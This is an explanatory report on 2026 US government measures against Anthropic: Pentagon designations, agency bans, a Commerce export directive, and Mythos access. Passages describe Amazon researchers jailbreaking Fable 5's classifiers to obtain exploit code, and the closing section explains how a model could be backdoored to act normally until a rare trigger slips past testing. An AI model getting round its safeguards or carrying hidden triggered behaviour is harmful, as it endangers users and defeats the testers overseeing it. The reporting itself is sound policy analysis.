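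The easiest case is a military contractor's use of Claude in unrelated commercial work. Judge Lin asked about a company that sells toilet paper to the military and uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, elsewhere in its business. Hegseth's post required such a company to stop either using Claude or selling to the Pentagon, but Hamilton agreed that it could keep doing both.

These concessions were about Section 3252, and the answer for the programmers seems to be different under Section 4713. On March 19, five days before the hearing, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that because of the Section 4713 designation, contractors "may not use" Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", a passage Anthropic quotes in its brief. This restriction rules out Claude in a weapon and doesn't affect commercial work, but on its face it also rules out coding with Claude for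 a military system.

In the same week, the government described the same activity as allowed under one designation and forbidden under the other. Both statements can be true, but a contractor had to obey the stricter one. Section 4713 may not actually forbid that activity. It lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency, and a programmer with a Claude subscription is not obviously subcontracting to Anthropic. This doubt made little practical difference because the Davies memorandum told contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on any defense contract.

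Hegseth never withdrew the boycott, even though his lawyers had abandoned it. At the March hearing, they refused to accept a court order against that part of the post and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". At the later summary judgment hearing, a government lawyer said the boycott was "no longer in case", according to notes published by Lawfare. The government also conceded in writing that no statute supported the boycott.

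Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, complained in March that millions of people had read the post and few of them followed court filings. Hamilton replied that he had just explained what the post meant, so there was nothing left to clarify. Mongan had the stronger argument. Several law firms had already warned clients that the government's actions might apply very broadly, and some suggested that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the boycott by quietly declining to renew contracts with firms that kept using Claude, as the district court pointed out in August.

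### How civilian agencies complied in the first week

Hegseth's designations applied only to the Pentagon's own procurement. Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post, some within hours. On Friday evening, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately". The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with the reason given as "Per POTUS", meaning the president. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model.

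Other agencies acted after the weekend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's message on Monday, March 2, and by the end of the week Anthropic's models were gone from his department's systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear warheads, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had firewalls set up to block staff from using Claude.

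Other agencies were more tentative. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access only "until further guidance is received". Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude but also asked staff to identify what depended on it and what could replace it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found from agency records that eight civilian agencies had issued orders ending their use of Anthropic's products. For five more (Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission), it found steps toward compliance but no clear final decision. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four others, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

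The government's lawyers called the agencies' moves away from Claude "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. Agencies may change which model they use, but these agencies did not claim to have compared products or found a fault in Claude, and several wrote that they were following the president's order. The timing was also the reverse of what one would expect from a security measure. Housing regulators and personnel officials gave up Claude on the first evening, while the Pentagon, whose safety was supposedly at stake, was still using it in the war on Iran when Davies's memorandum went out.

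On April 3, the day after the court's order took effect, the General Services Administration (GSA) said it was restoring Anthropic's technology "to the status quo". Agencies could again use Claude in the GSA's chat service and buy it through the GSA's main purchasing schedule. The Section 4713 designation stayed in force at the Pentagon because the judge in San Francisco had no power to review it.

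## Why were Anthropic's newest models withdrawn the day before the post?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreigners from using them, and it could not tell which of its users were foreign. A day earlier, officials had heard that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the directive required

The June 12 directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. A "foreign person" here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and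 civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law treats showing a foreigner how a controlled technology works as exporting it to that person's country, since they could take the knowledge home. On Lutnick's reading, Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5 to France if it let a French programmer, even one of its own employees, use the model in San Francisco.

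Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Commerce tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately, without public rulemaking. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that the administration must have known a total shutdown was the company's only option.

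### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers had been testing Fable 5 since its release on June 9. They used a series of prompts to get it to provide information that its safeguards were supposed to withhold and that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Information first reported Jassy's calls to officials, according to GeekWire. The Wall Street Journal then reported what he had told Bessent and others, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

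Jassy may not have set out to get the models banned. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else, and officials urged him to take it to Bessent. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies'. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to hurt the company. At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

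An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and no one has published a record of the calls. The Journal reported that Trump approved the controls despite reservations about hindering innovation.

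In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but the outlet could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

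Officials also had an earlier reason to distrust Anthropic. The company had shown the government a list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos Preview, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it, according to a Washington Post story summarized in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Gizmodo cautioned that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman,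 owns the Post.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor because it had exposed only simple, known vulnerabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested its claim that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the technique gave hackers in China nothing they couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

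These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic got some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with her, and after reading it she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

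The design of the safeguards helps explain the disagreement. Fable 5 has filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past the filters would still reach only harmless material. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got no further than that. An official could fairly reply that a filter had failed within days of release, on a model whose maker had warned about its hacking abilities. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

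Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. So the administration's request for a fix was not absurd, but 90 minutes was far too little time to make one. Herrera and Nolan reported that, according to press accounts, officials also demanded safeguards that no one could ever get around. Many security experts think no developer can currently build those.

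### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither obviously justifies a ban that applies the same restrictions to British hospitals and Russian spy agencies.

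The larger doubt was whether using an AI model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, cites Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

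The government's best answer is probably that access may let some of the technology leak out through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the replies. Anthropic has complained of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the argument but doubts it, by analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner a finished program, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

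Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was less critical of the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain risk designation, which he called legally dubious. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what an attacker needed. That theory fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground."

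Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, while Anthropic chose to negotiate. Anthropic could hardly object to the principle, because Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The essay also called for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic complained that the directive had come without a transparent or fair process.

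### How access came back

The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned only for a set of US organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others.

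In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, and computing power for their research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

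### Does the directive support Hegseth?

Hegseth implied that the directive proved he had been right in February, but it has less in common with the February measure than the timing of his post suggests.

| | The Pentagon's exclusion | The June 12 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Hegseth | Lutnick |
| Legal power | Sections 3252 and 4713, on government purchasing | The Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
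| Products covered | All of Anthropic's | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who was to lose access | The Pentagon, and contractors on its work | Foreign nationals |
| Main concern | Anthropic might limit or disrupt military use | Foreign adversaries might misuse the models |
| What officials wanted | Fewer restrictions on use | Stronger safeguards |
| Later history | One designation still in force in late September | Withdrawn on June 30 |

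In both disputes, the government cited national security and Amodei refused a demand that came with a deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about Fable 5 and was "overly confident". The Journal's sources said that the administration had long doubted Anthropic could manage the risks of its new model, and that the Friday call with Amodei reinforced that doubt.

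This is the best evidence Hegseth can draw from the directive. A company that misjudges its own safeguards might misjudge other things the military depends on, and the NSA's reported push means the worry extended beyond the White House and Commerce. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 is dangerous because outsiders, such as a hacker abroad, might misuse the public product, and taking Claude off the Pentagon's networks does not prevent that.

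The directive also weakens Hegseth's defense of the exclusion. One official said the government restricted Anthropic's models partly because they were the most capable available. If so, the Pentagon loses more by doing without them. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the directive, and that the loss threatened to disrupt some of the agency's work. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so at least one part of Hegseth's own department had been using a model from the company he said he had thrown out.

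Hegseth objected to Anthropic as a supplier, not to its models. But two weeks after the directive, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for use by government agencies, which he presumably would not have done if he thought Anthropic was a threat to their systems.

The directive may also have grown partly out of the February quarrel. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had called Anthropic's limits reasonable, told Breaking Defense that even if the jailbreak was a legitimate concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta". If so, Hegseth's argument would be circular, because he would be citing the administration's hostility to Anthropic as evidence that the hostility was deserved. The warnings from Amazon and other companies suggest that a grudge was not the only motive. So does the treatment of OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners on June 26 at the government's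 request, although Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not change the legal fundamentals of Anthropic's lawsuits over the designations. She still expected the government to use it to suggest that Anthropic was risky, and Anthropic to use it to claim that officials were singling it out.

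## Why were other federal agencies asking for Mythos?

Other agencies wanted Mythos Preview because it could find the flaws in their networks before hackers did. Few had it. Anthropic decided who could use the model, and the White House had not told most agencies whether they could ask for it or what to do with it. The June 12 directive did not cause the limited access, since it covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

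### What Defense One reported

Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on federal technology, reported the complaints. Its story, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), drew on five anonymous sources. Defense One reprinted it for military readers as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, with a sharper subheading and an editor's note.

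Most of the anger was at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity. Chief information officers, who run their agencies' computer systems, complained that ONCD had not properly briefed them on Mythos. Some wanted to know how to scan their networks with it, and others why they didn't have it.

The first of the five people, who made the most serious charges, described "tremendous frustration" with ONCD. This person said the office had largely kept CIOs from making their own decisions about AI models while putting much of its energy into talks with industry. According to the same person, CIOs were "arbitrarily blocked" while they watched private companies use these models, and there was a "general prohibition" on anyone who wanted to engage further with Anthropic. A second person said, "Nobody briefed us."

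A third, who had talked with at least three CIOs, said they knew they couldn't wait for access, so they were asking private companies to help them patch faster, hear about new vulnerabilities sooner and automate more of the repairs.

The fourth person disagreed with parts of this, saying that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because an agency would still have to check each flaw the model reported and decide what to do about it. Some CIOs' offices were more eager for it than others, the person said, depending partly on how mature their security was. The person also said ONCD had in some cases lobbied for wider access to advanced models. That is compatible with the other complaints, since ONCD could have argued for access inside the White House and still told the agencies nothing. ONCD did not respond to the reporters, and Anthropic declined to comment.

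The only source for the "general prohibition" is one anonymous person, and its legal basis is unclear. In April, Axios mentioned a directive from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) against using Anthropic, but early that month the law firm Wiley knew of no government-wide instructions. The prohibition may have been an informal, unwritten understanding, which would also explain why CIOs found it arbitrary.

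The White House gave no briefings, so Anthropic gave its own. It met agency CIOs on May 7 and 8 to discuss defending their systems against attackers using models like Mythos Preview, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Members of the House Homeland Security Committee got a briefing in mid-May. The CIOs were thus learning about a powerful new hacking tool mainly from its maker, which was a poor arrangement even if everything Anthropic told them was accurate.

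Kelley and DiMolfetta published their story on June 10, two days before the directive and three days before Hegseth's post. The reprint carries the same reporting and does not mention export controls. The story therefore shows what agencies wanted before that weekend, but not how they reacted to Hegseth or to losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What "slapped down" meant

Defense One described the White House in its subheading as "slapped down for its attempt to ban Anthropic products". A second reprint, in Washington Technology, has neither that phrase nor the editor's note, so Defense One probably added both.

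The phrase refers to Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26, which suspended the February 27 directives and the Section 3252 designation. The editor's note went a little further, stating that a judge had "ruled" the government's actions arbitrary and capricious. A preliminary injunction is a provisional judgment about who is likely to win, and Lin did not issue her final ruling until late August.

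The injunction did not require the Pentagon or anyone else to use Claude. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government while the case continued.

Civilian CIOs could therefore buy Claude again, but Mythos Preview was harder to get, because Anthropic had not put it on general sale.

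### Why they wanted it and why it was scarce

A model like Mythos Preview reads large amounts of software and system data, then reports weaknesses and how an attacker might exploit them, for human defenders to review. An attacker can use the same findings to break in. Federal agencies hold email, employee records and other data that foreign governments have tried to steal for years, and a CIO had to assume that hackers would soon have a similar model.

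The Energy Department and the Treasury had a second reason to want Mythos. They help protect the electric grid and the financial system, respectively, and could use the model to learn where companies and local governments were vulnerable. An administration official told Axios that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic didn't matter to an Energy Department worried about a Chinese attack on the grid. "So you want Anthropic," the official said. Anthropic's two usage restrictions would rarely interfere with this work.

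Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the director of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One, a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorized exercise to test internal networks. The correction removes the suggestion that Mythos acted on its own, but it doesn't establish how many systems the testers got into.

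Anthropic handed out access through Project Glasswing, a program it launched in early April so that selected organizations could repair their systems before comparable models became common. About 40 organizations had the model at first, and Anthropic named only 12 of them. On June 2 it announced roughly 150 new partners, in fields such as power, water and health care. (Defense One later gave 150 as the program's total.)

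Around the end of April, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint".

Within the government, access to Mythos had little to do with which agencies most needed to defend civilian networks. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* cites a Politico report that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began testing the model before Anthropic had acknowledged it existed. Staff at two or more other large agencies had asked Anthropic for access despite Trump's ban.

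The NSA also had Mythos, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* on the agency. One of them said use was spreading within the Pentagon despite the designation. Britain's intelligence services could use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies and critical industries, had no access to Mythos. Anthropic had briefed it on the model in April but left it out of the first group to get access. CISA was already weakened, having lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced its troubles partly to Trump's memory of Chris Krebs, a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

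### The White House's course, April to June

In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed people who had asked about Mythos. He wrote that the administration was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", and that OMB and ONCD expected to tell them more "in the coming weeks". When Bloomberg reported this as a plan to give agencies access, an OMB spokesperson denied that any policy was changing and said, "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). Almost eight weeks later, CIOs were still complaining that they had heard nothing.

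On April 17 Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Sources told Axios that the next steps would concern how departments other than the Pentagon used Mythos.

Later that month the White House began drafting a way around the Pentagon's designation. Axios reported that officials were inviting companies to "table reads" of possible guidance, some of which would have reversed OMB's directive against using Anthropic. One source said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". The White House responded that any announcement would come from the president and that anything else was speculation.

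The plan slipped, and by the end of the week the talks were in flux and no draft was final, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. On May 21 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because he disliked the text and reportedly feared it would hold back innovation.

Trump signed a reduced version of the executive order on June 2. It asked agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds. It also called for a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the government would have 30 days for its review, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental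 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

If this was the order that officials soon accused Anthropic of failing to "honor", the complaint is hard to follow. Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), and Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The order had hardly any terms to break by then, though the company could have ignored its spirit.

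On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum called for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models against foreign theft.

The memorandum could help or hurt Anthropic. An intelligence agency could cite it as a reason to use the best model available. But it also directed agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Pentagon officials could easily have argued that Anthropic fit that description.

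Neither document resolved the issue for the CIOs. The memorandum covered military and intelligence work. The order addressed agencies' access to advanced models, but the CIOs' complaints were published eight days after Trump signed it.

### Policy division or legal caution?

The White House may have been silent because its officials disagreed about Anthropic. In April, one official told Axios that the company's talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon. Another accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find friends in government, and said, "They're succeeding." Around the end of the month, Hegseth told Congress that the company was "run by an ideological lunatic", so any guidance letting agencies work with Anthropic would have publicly overruled him.

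Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said that when one agency makes policy through a contract, its terms can become the policy of the whole administration, and that other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". Even the Pentagon wanted an exception of sorts. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Emil Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" on CNBC. This let him take an interest in the model while keeping the designation.

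Government lawyers would have had reasons to avoid written guidance. The government was still defending the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, and Anthropic could have cited any guidance encouraging civilian agencies to use Mythos as proof that officials did not believe their own warnings. Guidance telling agencies to stay away would have risked conflict with Judge Lin's suspension of Trump's order. OMB's reply in April, that there were "no policy changes" and no policy process, reads as if a lawyer had reviewed it.

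This is an inference, though, and none of the people quoted in the June story blamed the lawsuits. The White House's behavior doesn't fit it very well either. An administration worried mainly about creating evidence would not have invited companies to read draft guidance aloud, or published friendly remarks about a meeting with Amodei. There is better evidence for the division, and it explains why nobody finished the drafts. Legal caution may have made it easier to leave them unfinished.

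There may also have been more ordinary causes. Several senior people at ONCD, including its head of policy, were planning to leave. The White House had also been considering a plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks with Mythos on their behalf, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Each CIO would then not have needed separate permission. That was a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, and it could explain why ONCD was holding the CIOs back, though not why nobody told them.

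### What agencies got after June

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, about when the CIOs' complaints appeared. A week later, it still had no clear parameters from ONCD for using the model, an official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). On June 10, CISA also issued a binding directive on how agencies should secure their networks. Its acting director had described the plan as a push to address the most urgent risks first, and warned that AI was no "magic wand" for agencies with old and neglected systems.

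The June 12 directive did not change CISA's access to Mythos, but it caused confusion at the NSA, where some analysts learned on June 19 that they were losing the model. One source thought the NSA might keep earlier versions under older arrangements, but the official who corrected Warner said the agency's testing teams had lost Mythos altogether.

By July a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government software, focusing on agencies' code repositories, and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, according to anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine. The sources did not name the agencies or give a figure, so it is hard to judge how much of the CIOs' demand this met. Lutnick's clearance of Mythos 5 in late June had also given some agencies access to the newer model.

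Claude itself returned to civilian agencies more openly. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic added Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, to its platform for government customers. The Department of Health and Human Services had locked its staff out of Claude in March, and a Food and Drug Administration employee predicted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". By October 20 the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, ahead of a wider contest among AI suppliers, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

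A week later, the General Services Administration announced a 40 percent discount on Claude for all federal agencies, with no minimum purchase. By then a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, but civilian agencies kept buying from the company. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) described Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid.

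Discounted access to Claude is not permission to run Mythos on an agency's network, and FedScoop's account of the discount mentions neither Mythos nor ONCD. The CIOs may have got much of the access they wanted without getting the guidance.

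## What reasons did the Pentagon give, and do they hold up?

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude, that Claude's built-in limits might make it refuse military work, and that the company's behavior made both risks credible. The Pentagon's lawyers gave up the most alarming version of the tampering argument, in which Anthropic switches Claude off during a battle. The argument about refusals has held up best, and a federal appeals court relied on it in September.

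Hegseth mentioned none of this in his post, although he had just formally decided to keep the designation. On June 4, nine days before the post, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision. Anthropic also filed a second petition, apparently against that decision, and the court joined it to the first on June 24, according to the docket published by Krumins and Ligon.

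The Pentagon's reasons come from a March 2 memorandum, two declarations that Emil Michael gave the San Francisco court later that month, and what government lawyers wrote and argued over the following months. The lawyers' summary judgment brief cites news stories from as late as June, so it roughly reflects the government's case as it stood by the time of the post.

### The Michael memo

Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday, March 2, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale. The only older document the government offered in support was a due diligence report that a vendor prepared on February 26, two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation. Judge Rita Lin saw no evidence in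 the report for the risks Michael described.

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He argued that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. Claude might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in).

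He then gave his account of how a contract negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law, and rose again when it claimed an approval role in military operations. According to him, Anthropic then used the talks for publicity and grew hostile in the press, and finally its leaders questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations.

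The approval role Michael referred to was the real-time calls for exceptions that, he said, Anthropic's leaders had described in December. Offering to relax a contract term is very different from having a place in the chain of command, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

Michael was also an odd choice of assessor. Pentagon regulations give the job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that his own office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025, and it may well have had more expertise. But Anthropic had been turning him down for three months when he judged it to be hostile.

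### Could Anthropic disable Claude during an operation?

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. For national security systems, Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in deployment. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told the district court that an installed model can't change or degrade on its own, and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down.

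Anthropic also can't send out a patch, as a software company would. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon tests and approves it. So the drift that Michael described could not happen to a model already in use. Claude Gov does contain a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model.

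The government did not dispute any of this. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the memo before the designation.

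The government was still making a version of the argument in Washington on May 19, when Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic clearly had the technical ability to "interfere with and even prevent" the use of Claude in critical operations, according to Courthouse News. She may have meant changes made before delivery, in which case she was restating the argument about updates in stronger terms.

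Anthropic had no way to switch off the Claude models installed on Pentagon networks, but Michael's mistake is an easy one to make because the company can intervene in the commercial version of Claude while people are using it. On June 12, responding to a government order, it switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours. Hegseth, who posted the next day, may have thought he was watching what Michael had warned about. Ramasamy's evidence may not cover every way officials reach the newer models.

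### Could a new model hide something?

By the summer the government's main fear was "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic would secretly build unwanted behavior into a future version of its model before handing it over. James Harlow of the Justice Department explained the fear at a July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026). Harlow said that the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specifications, but it can't do that with a model, and each update gives the company another chance to slip in a new guardrail.

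He was right that models are opaque. The Pentagon guards against this by testing them together with the cloud providers that host Claude. According to the district court, testers give each new model prompts that imitate its real work, then compare the results with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Tests like these should catch a model that often makes mistakes or refuses ordinary requests, but they are less suited to catching sabotage. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a rare trigger appeared, and testers who never came across the trigger would approve it.

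The government conceded, though, that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin asked whether a drone maker could just as easily hide a self-destruct component in a shipment. Harlow answered that AI is different even from traditional software because it is so enormous and so hard to inspect. That concern applies to every AI supplier, including the ones the Pentagon was switching to.

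The government also gave no evidence that its testing was inadequate. Michael had mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government never claimed that the audit had found anything malicious. Clean results are weaker evidence here than elsewhere, because well-hidden sabotage would pass an audit too. But if that were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could buy from nobody. To exclude only one company, it would need a particular reason to suspect that company more than the rest.

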